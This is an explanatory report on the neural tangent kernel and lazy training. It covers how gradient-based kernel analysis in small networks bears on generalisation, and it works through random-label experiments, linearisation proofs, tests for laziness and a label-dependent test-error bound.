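# The neural tangent kernel regime and generalisation: what gradient-norm and gradient-alignment results in small networks show

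## Training, test error and kernels: the background

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with known answers on a set of examples and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the errors. The network is useful only if it also does well on examples not used in training. Researchers call this generalisation, and they have no complete theory of when deep networks achieve it, but they do have a theory for one limiting case. A very wide network with suitably scaled parameters trains like a kernel method, an older kind of predictor that works by comparing inputs with one another. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, comes from the network's gradients. Mathematicians can calculate the test error of such a network, and in the limit, statements about the size of gradients or the agreement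 between them have exact consequences. Practical networks often operate far from the limit, so it matters how far these statements apply to them.

### The network, the loss and the gradient

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network on an input x, where θ is the vector of all its parameters. A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, but a single number is enough for most of the theory. The training set consists of n pairs (x_i, y_i), each an input with its label. The residual on example i is the output minus the label,

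r_i = f(x_i; θ) − y_i,

and the squared loss averages the squares of the residuals:

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ r_i².

Two different gradients follow from this. The output gradient, ∇f(x; θ), is the vector of derivatives of the network's output on one input with respect to every parameter. No label appears in it. The loss gradient is the corresponding vector for the training loss, and the chain rule gives

∇L(θ) = (1/n) Σ r_i ∇f(x_i; θ).

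Each term r_i ∇f(x_i; θ) is the gradient of a single example's loss, r_i²/2, and is called the per-example loss gradient. Labels affect it only through the residual r_i. A small loss gradient over the whole training set does not necessarily mean that the errors are small. Suppose the training set has two examples, with the same output gradient and residuals of +1 and −1. Their terms cancel and the loss gradient is zero, although the network is wrong on both.

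Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Along that path, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared norm of its gradient.

Theorists usually work with gradient flow because it is easier to solve, but real training takes finite steps. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review the evidence on gradient descent that uses the full training set in every step. The sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the loss surface, typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. On a quadratic loss, any higher curvature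 would make the steps overshoot by growing amounts. In a real network the parameters oscillate instead, and their average path resembles gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature. Theorems about plain gradient flow are therefore safest to apply to runs whose sharpness stays well below 2/η.

### Test error and the random-label experiment

Test error is the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. Experimenters estimate it on held-out examples. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. The gap is easy to confuse with test error, but a classifier that guesses at random has high test error and almost no gap.

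A model that interpolates fits every training label exactly. Its training error is zero, so the gap between training and test error equals the test error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that with noisy data, where even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples, an interpolating classifier has a gap of at least q, however much data it trains on.

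Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error using the learner's capacity, roughly the range of labellings it can fit. A learner that can fit only a few labellings, and still fits the data, has probably found a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this could explain the success of neural networks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They gave every training image a random label and retrained the same networks with the same settings.

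The table shows accuracy in per cent, without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The other two networks are fully connected; one has three hidden layers and the other has one, with 512 units in each layer. All four reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels.

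| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 × 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 × 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Zhang and colleagues found that networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. When the researchers randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as that fraction grew, which corresponds to the chance accuracy of 10 per cent.

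So the same architecture, with the same number of parameters and the same optimiser, can fit its training set and then either predict well on new data or do no better than chance. The ability to fit therefore cannot explain generalisation, and neither can any other property that ignores the labels. This rules out several standard explanations. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well a class of functions can match random labels of +1 and −1. For networks like these it must be close to its maximum of 1, which makes the generalisation bound based on it trivially true. Explicit regularisation does not explain generalisation either. Data augmentation and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, a real gain, but the network already predicted well without them.

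Ten years later, Sterkenburg and colleagues still treat the result as an unsolved puzzle, but they don't think it contradicts any theorem. Classical theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when capacity is low, and does not cover a high-capacity learner that happens to suit its data. They are more critical of the popular reply that training selects the simplest of the many functions that fit, because in their view no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to low test error.

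In this experiment, a network's output gradients before the first training step are the same whether the labels are true or random, so those gradients alone cannot explain the difference between the row entries of 52 and 10 per cent. An explanation must also use the labels, either through the residuals or by comparing the gradients with the function to be learned.

### Kernels and kernel regression

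Kernel machines also behave like this. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018) reports that, on six real and two synthetic datasets, kernel machines fitted their training data exactly or nearly so and predicted very well, even with heavy noise in the labels. One family of kernels fitted random labels easily. These results are encouraging for theory because kernel methods are far simpler to analyse than deep networks.

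A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs. The widely used Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For the mathematics to work, the score must equal an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ turns each input into a list of features. Kernel regression then predicts by weighted similarity:

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i).

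The prediction for a new input is a sum over the training examples, in which each example contributes its similarity to the new input multiplied by a weight α_i. Solving Kα = y gives the weights that make the predictions on the training inputs match their labels y, where the kernel matrix K is the n × n table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs.

Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent leads to the same formula. If a model is linear in the features, f(x) = w·φ(x), and training starts from w = 0, each step adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors to w, so w is always a weighted sum of them, Σ α_i φ(x_i). If training continues until every label fits, the coefficients α_i must satisfy Kα = y. With more features than examples, infinitely many vectors w would fit the labels, and gradient descent finds the shortest.

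How easily a kernel accommodates a given set of labels depends on the eigenvectors of K. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training examples that K merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Consider two training inputs whose similarity is 0.8, so that K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The pattern (1, 1), in which both inputs have the same label, has eigenvalue 1.8. The pattern (1, −1), in which they have opposite labels, has eigenvalue 0.2. Kernel regression can fit either one exactly:

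- Labels (1, 1) need weights of about (0.56, 0.56), and the squared length of w is 1.1.
- Labels (1, −1) need weights of (5, −5), and the squared length of w is 10.

Training speed also differs. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the component of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−λt/n). This component falls to a tenth of its starting size after 2.6 units of time for the pattern (1, 1) and after 23 units for (1, −1). Similar inputs are therefore faster to fit, and need a function of smaller norm, when their labels are similar than when their labels are opposite.

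This suggests how the same learner can behave so differently on true and random labels. Random labels spread evenly, on average, over all the eigenvectors, including the many with small eigenvalues. Labels that reflect some regularity in the inputs may concentrate on the few with large eigenvalues, depending on the kernel and the task.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fit noisy samples of a smooth curve using polynomials with more terms than there are data points. With their standard choice of polynomials, the eigenvalue for degree m is proportional to 2/(2m + 1), so the eigenvalue for degree ten is 1/21 of the eigenvalue for a constant. Gradient descent therefore fits as much of the data as possible with low-degree terms and adds only small amounts of the high-degree terms to fit the noise. The fitted function passes through every noisy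 point and still follows the curve. This preference for low degrees would not help if the target were made up mostly of high-degree terms.

The choice of kernel has a large effect on test error for real images. Zhang and colleagues solved Kα = y for CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels and got a test error of 46 per cent, slightly better than the fully connected networks in the table. When they first passed the images through a layer of random convolutional filters, the error fell to 17 per cent. Neither version used regularisation.

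In their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, even though the length of the solution w rose from about 220 to 390. A shorter w is therefore not a sign of a better predictor in general. Lengths can be compared within one kernel, but comparing them across two may mean little. This supports some of Sterkenburg and colleagues' scepticism about simplicity. There are theorems about the shortest interpolating solution in linear regression, as Lavie and colleagues note, but they depend heavily on explicit conditions on the distribution of the data.

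### What counts as a small network

Most experiments on gradients and generalisation use networks of two or three layers, or a small convolutional network, on artificial data, MNIST or CIFAR-10. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) is a typical example. It measures how far the loss gradients of different examples agree, using a fully connected network with hidden layers of 500, 300 and 100 units and a small convolutional network with three layers of 16, 32 and 32 channels. No experiment took more than a few hours on a single graphics processor.

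Researchers can measure nearly everything in networks this small. The fully connected network for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, has about 574,000 parameters. Fort and colleagues typically compared gradients on about 500 images, and those gradients take up just over a gigabyte of memory. For a language model with 100 billion parameters, 500 gradients would take up about 200 terabytes.

Small networks can also be trained many times quickly. This matters because two runs that differ only in their random starting point end with slightly different test accuracies, so a single run can't reliably show a small effect. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, calculates that with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points between runs, confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs. Those runs take 11 hours for a standard network that trains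 in five minutes, and just over seven minutes for Jordan's. Jordan's is a convolutional network with 1.97 million parameters, near the upper end of what this report counts as small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used hundreds of thousands of trained networks to study the variation between runs. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) used Jordan's network to compare training algorithms, at 3.68 seconds a run on a consumer graphics card.

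*Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) compares small-scale experiments to genetics, where much of the basic knowledge came from fruit flies and peas. The comparison is fair as long as the small system shows the effect being studied, and sometimes it does not. On MNIST, a linear classifier reaches 94 per cent accuracy and both fully connected and convolutional networks exceed 99 per cent, so the scores reveal little about what an architecture contributes. On a one-dimensional dataset that Greydanus designed to make such differences visible, the linear classifier scores 32 per cent, the fully connected network 68 and the convolutional network 94.

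A more serious difficulty is that a quantity can correlate with the generalisation gap without any causal link between them. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to test over 40 possible predictors of the gap. They warn that changing the batch size or width can alter both a predictor and the gap, even if neither affects the other. To illustrate this, they consider a hypothetical measure that depends on a network's depth and is otherwise random. Its rank correlation with the gap, on a scale from −1 to 1, would be 0.36 across all their networks, but it drops to 0.11 when they vary one setting at a time and average the results. Many studies of gradients produce a range of gaps by randomising different shares of the labels. Jiang and colleagues distrust such experiments because nobody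 trains on such data in practice.

Simon and colleagues address the objection that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. They concede that a full theory of large language models is a long way off, but answer that partial results already transfer. For example, an analysis of very wide networks yields rules for tuning the learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one. However, a learning rate is easier to transfer than a prediction of test error, and a small network may not train in the kernel-like way that makes its test error calculable. When, then, can we use a fact about gradients in a small network to infer something about test error, either for that network or for a larger one?

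## The neural tangent kernel and the lazy regime

The neural tangent kernel measures how much updating a network's parameters to correct its output on one training example changes its output on any other input. When the kernel stays nearly constant during training, the network trains like a kernel method. This can happen when the network is very wide, or when its outputs are multiplied by a large factor, even if the network is narrow.

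### How the outputs move

Under gradient flow, the parameters obey

dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σ r_i ∇f(x_i; θ).

By the chain rule, the output on any input x, inside the training set or outside it, changes at the rate ∇f(x; θ)·dθ/dt. Substituting for dθ/dt gives

df(x; θ)/dt = −(1/n) Σ k(x, x_i) r_i, with k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the function k as the neural tangent kernel, or tangent kernel for short. It is the inner product of the output gradients on two inputs, which makes it a kernel in the usual sense, with the output gradient as the feature vector. If k(x, x_i) is large and positive, a gradient step that lowers the output on x_i also lowers the output on x. If k(x, x_i) is zero, training on x_i has no immediate effect on the output on x.

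The labels do not move, so each residual changes at the same rate as its output. With the n residuals in a vector r and the kernel values between training inputs in an n × n matrix K, the equation becomes

dr/dt = −(1/n) K r.

This equation is exact for a differentiable network of any width, at every moment of gradient flow. It is hard to use because K is a sum over all the parameters, which may number in the trillions, as the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) point out. K also changes as the parameters change, and it depends on their random starting values.

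### What follows if the kernel is constant

If K stays fixed, the equation for r is linear and its solution is r(t) = exp(−Kt/n) r(0). For a residual along one eigenvector v of K, with r = cv and Kv = λv, the equation reduces to dc/dt = −(λ/n)c, so c decays at rate λ/n, as in ordinary kernel regression.

The same calculation gives the output on a new input. Let k(x) be the list of kernel values between x and the n training inputs, and f_0 the list of initial outputs on those inputs. If every eigenvalue of K is positive, training ends at

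f_∞(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y + [f_0(x) − k(x)·K⁻¹f_0].

The first term is kernel regression with the tangent kernel. The bracket is what remains of the network's random function from before training. It is zero at every training input, and zero everywhere if the network starts with zero output. If K had an eigenvalue of zero, the part of the residual along the corresponding eigenvector would never shrink. Jacot and colleagues rule this out in the infinite-width limit for distinct inputs of unit length, if the network has a hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial.

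A model with two parameters, both starting at zero, makes the formulas concrete. It has two training examples, with output gradients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) that never change, and its initial output is zero. The kernel matrix is the one from the earlier example of two similar inputs,

K = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]],

so the eigenvalues are again 1.8 and 0.2, and the rates λ/n are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Labels | Eigenvalue | Rate | Final parameters | Distance moved |
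|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.8 | 0.9 | (1, 0.33) | 1.05 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | (1, −3) | 3.16 |

The labels (1, 0) are an equal mixture of the two patterns. The model learns the shared part first, so the output on the second example rises to about 0.34 by time 2.7, even though it started at 0, the correct label. Learning the slower pattern then brings it back down. Training also changes the output on an unseen input with output gradient (0.6, 0.8). That output ends at 0.87 if the training labels are (1, 1), and at −1.8, outside the range of the labels, if they are (1, −1).

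### The linearised network

This model is linear in its parameters, which is the only way to have a perfectly constant tangent kernel. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, prove that the kernel is constant if and only if the output is a linear function of the parameters, up to a fixed offset. A real network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ_0 is:

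f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)·(θ − θ_0).

The linearised network's features are the output gradients at initialisation. These generally depend on the input x in a complicated way, so the network can still compute nonlinear functions of x.

Any smooth network stays close to its linearisation for the first few steps. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the network stays close to its linearisation until training stops. In the lazy regime, the loss falls a long way while the output gradients hardly change. In the feature-learning regime, which many papers call "rich", the hidden representations and the tangent kernel change substantially.

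### Why width keeps the kernel stable

Liu and colleagues show the mechanism in a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single number x as input:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ v_j σ(w_j x).

Here σ is a smooth activation function, each v_j is fixed at +1 or −1, and training adjusts the weights w_j, which start as random draws of order 1. The derivative of the output with respect to w_j is v_j σ′(w_j x) x/√m. Its square is of order 1/m, and k(x, x) is the sum of m such squares, so it is of order 1 at any width. This sum is an average over the m random units, so in a wide network it barely depends on the particular weights drawn.

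The kernel can change only if these derivatives change, and the second derivatives determine how fast they change. The second derivative with respect to w_j is v_j σ″(w_j x) x²/√m. Mixed second derivatives are zero because each weight feeds its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is diagonal. Its norm is its largest entry in absolute value, which is of order 1/√m. Widening the layer from 100 units to 10,000 leaves the kernel about as large as before and divides the Hessian's norm by about ten. Over any fixed distance in parameter space, the kernel changes by at most order 1/√m.

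Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for fully connected networks of any depth. As the layers become infinitely wide, one after another, the kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed function and stays there during any finite training period in which the total size of the residuals remains bounded. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to large finite widths, gradient descent with finite steps and training of unlimited length.

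A proof of this kind has to deal with an apparent circle. The kernel is stable if the parameters stay near their starting point, but the parameters stay near it only if the kernel is stable enough to bring the residuals down quickly. For gradient flow, Lee and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Assume that the parameters stay inside a small ball around their starting point. In a wide network, the output gradients barely change within the ball, so the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above a third of its infinite-width value, λ_min.
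2. The residuals then shrink at least exponentially.
3. The speed of the parameters is at most a constant times the size of the residuals. Adding up an exponentially shrinking speed gives a finite total distance.
4. Choose that distance as the radius of the ball.

To avoid circular reasoning, suppose the parameters reach the edge of the ball, and consider the first time they do. Steps 1 to 3 hold up to that time and imply that the parameters are still strictly inside the ball, which is a contradiction, so the parameters never reach the edge. A second argument adds up the effects of the small remaining kernel changes to show that the network's outputs stay within order 1/√m of the linearised network's, on both training and new inputs.

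The theorem requires a positive λ_min, a learning rate below a threshold and a sufficiently wide network. In the proof for gradient descent, the required width grows at least as fast as 1/λ_min⁴. If the two output gradients in the example above had an inner product of 0.98 instead of 0.8, the smaller eigenvalue would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and 1/λ_min⁴ would be 10,000 times as large. Near-duplicate inputs are common in real data, so the required width can be enormous.

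Experiments show laziness at much smaller widths. Lee and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, and the linearised network closely reproduced its training and test loss curves. They found similar agreement for a residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 images. In networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps, the change in the kernel fell almost as fast as 1/m as the width m grew, faster than the guaranteed 1/√m. The gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the size of the training set, so a width large enough for 128 examples may be too small for 50,000.

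Jacot and colleagues found that in four-layer networks of width 500, the kernel grew visibly within 200 steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. They also tested the prediction about eigenvectors on 512 MNIST digits. The largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and belonged to a nearly constant pattern; the second was 0.00108. They trained networks to add a multiple of the second eigenvalue's pattern to their initial function. The theory predicted that the outputs would move in a straight line towards the target, and wider networks strayed less from that line. Surprisingly, the narrower networks converged faster, perhaps because a growing kernel has the same effect as a rising learning rate.

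### Making a narrow network lazy

Chizat and colleagues argue that laziness comes from the scale of the model and does not require great width. Suppose that the initial outputs differ from the labels by a vector of size ‖r‖. To remove that error, the parameters must move a distance of about ‖r‖/‖∇f‖, where ‖∇f‖ is the overall size of the output gradients. Over that distance, the gradients change by about ‖∇²f‖·‖r‖/‖∇f‖, where ‖∇²f‖ is the size of the second derivatives. Dividing by ‖∇f‖ gives the relative change:

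κ = ‖r‖ · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖².

If κ, measured at initialisation, is much smaller than 1, the network can fit its labels before its output gradients change much. Multiplying the network's output by s multiplies its first and second derivatives by s, so the ratio ‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖² is divided by s. If the initial output is zero, ‖r‖ stays the same and κ falls as 1/s. Experimenters can make the initial output zero by subtracting the initial function from the network, or by pairing each hidden unit with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign.

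The effect can be calculated exactly for the one-parameter model f = s(θ + θ²), with θ starting at 0 and a single label of 1. The tangent kernel is the square of the slope, s²(1 + 2θ)². When the output reaches the label, the kernel is (1 + 4/s) times its initial value. It has grown fivefold if s = 1, but by only 4 per cent if s = 100, in which case θ has moved only to 0.0099.

Simon and colleagues reproduce a demonstration by Chizat and colleagues in a network with two-dimensional inputs and one hidden layer of 200 units. This student network is trained to match a teacher, a fixed network with three hidden units that supplies the labels. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely move. Both students have the same architecture and width, so width alone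 does not determine the regime.

Large initial weights can have the same effect. In a two-layer network without biases that uses rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged), doubling every initial weight multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights in student networks of 50 units, with 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 training examples. Test loss rose with the scale until it levelled off at the value for the linearised model.

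For a two-layer network that adds up m units and multiplies the sum by s, they show that the expected κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ms). With s = 1/√m, which corresponds to the usual weight scaling, both terms vanish as the network widens. With s = 1/m, the second term does not vanish, and the infinitely wide network can keep learning features. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found a matching boundary in deeper networks. If the weights already have the usual scaling, also multiplying the output by a factor well above 1/√m makes training lazy, so the boundary is near 0.1 at width 100 and near 0.01 at width 10,000, up to a constant factor.

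Liu and colleagues object that rescaling does not explain the original results on wide networks. Multiplying the output by s is equivalent to dividing the labels by s, so the network has very little to learn. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues analysed, the labels are not rescaled and the initial outputs are not negligible; κ is small because the Hessian shrinks with width. The objection is about why κ is small, and a small κ is still a condition for laziness.

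Chizat and colleagues also tested whether image classifiers that perform well are lazy. On CIFAR-10, a widened version of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7 per cent test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent when its output was multiplied by ten million to make training lazy. For a widened residual network, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the ordinary networks were not lazy, but weaker evidence about how well the tangent kernel could predict, because the lazy networks reached only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent accuracy on their own training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this low training accuracy to a poorly conditioned kernel, whose very wide spread of eigenvalues makes some patterns extremely slow to learn.

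### What theorists gain

The loss of a neural network is usually a non-convex function of its parameters, and there is no general formula for where gradient descent will end. In the lazy regime, training reduces to linear regression, and the formulas above give the outputs at every moment. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above a positive number λ, the residuals shrink at least as fast as exp(−λt/n), which proves that training converges.

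The architecture enters these formulas only through the kernel. In the infinite-width limit, Jacot and colleagues compute the kernel one layer at a time. Adding a layer changes it according to

k_new(x, x′) = k_old(x, x′) S(x, x′) + C(x, x′).

C is the covariance between the deeper network's random initial outputs on the two inputs, and it accounts for training the new last layer. The first term accounts for training all the layers below. S is the average, over random hidden units, of the product of the activation function's slopes on the two inputs. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so for ReLUs S is the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. In the first hidden layer of a network without biases, this probability is 1/2 for inputs that point in the same direction, 1/4 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite inputs. The depth, the activation function and the scale of the initial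 weights determine the whole kernel, regardless of the individual weights' values. Theorists can use the kernel to calculate the expected test error.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the network generalises from training inputs to new ones using similarities fixed before training, so nothing it learns about the task can improve them. Simon and colleagues note that linearised networks often overestimate how many examples a network needs.

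### Width, laziness, overparametrisation and small movement

Infinite width does not guarantee laziness, as the 1/m scaling shows, though discussions of this regime often treat the two as the same. Liu and colleagues give two further exceptions, which apply even with the usual scaling. If the network applies a non-linear function to its final output, or contains a narrow bottleneck layer between its wide ones, the Hessian does not become negligible as the other layers widen, and the kernel can change during training.

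Overparametrisation, which means having more parameters than the training set requires, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lazy training. The ordinary VGG-11 network has millions of parameters for 50,000 images and fits 99.9 per cent of them, yet it is far from lazy. The two-parameter model has no excess parameters but is exactly linear. Chizat and colleagues prove that a large output multiplier makes training lazy even in a model with too few parameters to fit its data. Such a model converges to a local minimum, and better solutions may exist further away.

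Small parameter movement is the most misleading of the four, because whether the movement is small depends on how one measures it. In a wide lazy network, each weight moves by about 1/√m, but there are at least m weights, so the total Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared movements) does not shrink with width. To change an output by a given amount, the parameters must move at least that amount divided by the largest gradient norm along the way. In the two-parameter model with labels (1, −1), they move a distance of 3.16 and the kernel does not change. In a wide network with a non-linear output, every weight may move only slightly while the kernel changes substantially. Liu and colleagues construct such a network for which gradient descent still provably converges, so successful training does not require a constant kernel. It is enough that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue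 stays bounded away from zero.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the word "lazy", arguing that earlier work looked only at single hidden units and that whole hidden layers do evolve in this regime. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure change. If each of m activations changes by about 1/√m, the layer's activation vector moves a distance of order 1. But that vector has length about √m, so its relative change still vanishes as the layer widens.

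### How to test a finite network

The most direct test for lazy training is to compute the finite network's own tangent kernel, called the empirical tangent kernel, on a fixed set of inputs before and after training. A common measure of the change is ‖K_T − K_0‖/‖K_0‖, where K_0 and K_T are the initial and final kernel matrices and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value near zero indicates lazy training, although no agreed threshold separates the regimes.

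The comparison should use the network's own initial kernel, because Lee and colleagues found that it predicted training better than the infinite-width formula did. At width m, the initial kernel differs from the infinite-width one by about 1/√m, while training changed the initial kernel by only about 1/m. A fairly small network can therefore be lazy even though its kernel differs from the infinite-width one.

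The kernel can also change a lot without changing the function the network learns. If training multiplies every entry by the same factor, as in a uniform version of the growth that Jacot and colleagues saw, the network follows the same path to that function, but faster. Dividing each kernel matrix by its norm before comparing them removes this difference in scale.

The second test, which bears more directly on test error, is to train the linearised network on the same data with the same steps and measure how far its outputs on held-out inputs are from those of the real network. The distance should be small compared with the effect under study, because a linearisation whose test accuracy is off by five points cannot explain a difference of two points. The distance also depends on the loss function. With the cross-entropy loss, a common choice for classifiers, some outputs keep growing for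 as long as training continues. Lee and colleagues found that the network and its linearisation can then end up far apart if they separated noticeably early in training.

For ReLU networks, Chizat and colleagues used a check that takes less computation. They measured the share of units that are active on the same inputs before and after training. A value near 100 per cent strongly suggests that the network behaved like its linearisation. The ratio κ can be computed without training. A small κ indicates that the network will be lazy, but a large κ does not rule this out.

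Test accuracy does not reliably show whether a network is in the lazy or the rich (feature-learning) regime. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) reports that a four-layer network, trained on MNIST images with the labels encoded in them, generalised worse with feature-learning dynamics than with lazy training. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) proposes a measure of the hidden representations, based on how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes. In its experiments on two-layer networks, the measure rose as the authors moved training from lazy to rich.

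All these tests depend on where the comparison starts. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), which applies the tangent kernel to a fit of particle-physics data, predicts an early phase in which the kernel changes quickly, followed by a lazy phase in which it is nearly constant. A network with these two phases fails the tests if the comparison starts at initialisation, but passes if it starts at a checkpoint in the lazy phase. The constant-kernel formulas then apply from that checkpoint onwards, but the training labels have already influenced the kernel.

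## What a fixed kernel predicts about test error

The best reason to study the lazy regime is that theorists can calculate a network's test error there, which nobody can do for deep networks in general. Some results give an upper limit on the test error that holds for nearly every training set. Others give a formula for the average test error over many training sets, which is far more accurate than the upper limit but relies on an approximation.

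### A bound that depends on the labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a bound that can be computed before training. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. Gradient descent on the squared loss adjusts the first-layer weights, while the output weights keep their random values of +1 or −1. For inputs of unit length, the infinitely wide network has the tangent kernel

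k(x, x′) = u(π − arccos u)/2π, where u = x·x′.

Let K be the matrix of this kernel on the training inputs. With high probability, the test loss is at most

√(2 yᵀK⁻¹y / n)

plus a smaller term that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. The loss here can be any measure between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct output and changes no faster than the output does. If the labels are +1 and −1, the same expression limits the share of new examples that the network misclassifies.

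The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared distance that the parameters move during training. In a linearised network that starts with zero output, the total movement is Σ α_i ∇f(x_i) with Kα = y, and its squared length is αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y. In the two-example model this is 1.11 for the labels (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1), the squares of the distances 1.05 and 3.16. The proof turns the distance into a bound in three steps:

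1. A sufficiently wide network ends training within a distance of about B = √(yᵀK⁻¹y) from its initial weights.
2. The networks within that distance have a Rademacher complexity of at most about B/√(2n).
3. By a standard theorem, test loss exceeds training loss by at most twice the complexity, plus a small term. Training loss is nearly zero, which leaves 2B/√(2n) = √(2B²/n).

The experiment of Zhang and colleagues ruled out explanations that ignore the labels, but this bound depends on the labels through the distance B. If v_j is the eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ_j, then yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ (v_j·y)²/λ_j, so labels that align with eigenvectors with small eigenvalues make this sum large. For random labels of +1 and −1, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is Σ 1/λ_j. The diagonal entries of K are all 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2 and the sum of their inverses is at least 2n. Putting 2n into the bound gives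 2, which is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1, as it should be when the labels are unpredictable.

For some targets, yᵀK⁻¹y stays below a fixed number as the training set grows, so the bound falls as 1/√n. Arora and colleagues prove this for (β·x)^p, where β is a fixed vector and p is 1 or even, and for sums of such terms. Their result leaves out odd powers above 1 because the kernel's expansion in powers of x·x′ contains only the first power and the even ones.

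They also computed K for two classes of MNIST images and two of CIFAR images. True labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This difference also explains why random labels take longer to fit. When they replaced a growing share of true labels with random ones, the bound's main term rose almost in step with the measured test error. However, Jiang and colleagues distrust experiments of this kind, and this one does not show that the bound can rank networks trained on true labels.

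The assumptions are severe. The training examples must be independent draws from the test distribution, the smallest eigenvalue of K must be positive, and the initial weights must be small. The accompanying theorem on training requires a width that grows as n⁷, or about 10²¹ units for 1,000 examples, ignoring other factors. Independent label noise with standard deviation σ also adds at least 2nσ² to the average of yᵀK⁻¹y, so the bound stays near 2σ or above however large n becomes.

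### The average over training sets

To predict the typical test error rather than bound it, theorists describe the kernel through its eigenfunctions. A function φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if averaging k(x, x′)φ(x′) over random inputs x′ gives λφ(x). On n random training inputs, K has an eigenvector close to the values of φ at those inputs, with an eigenvalue of about nλ, unless λ is very small. Any target the kernel can express is a sum Σ c_i φ_i(x), and the test error depends on how much of each coefficient c_i the trained model recovers from the n examples.

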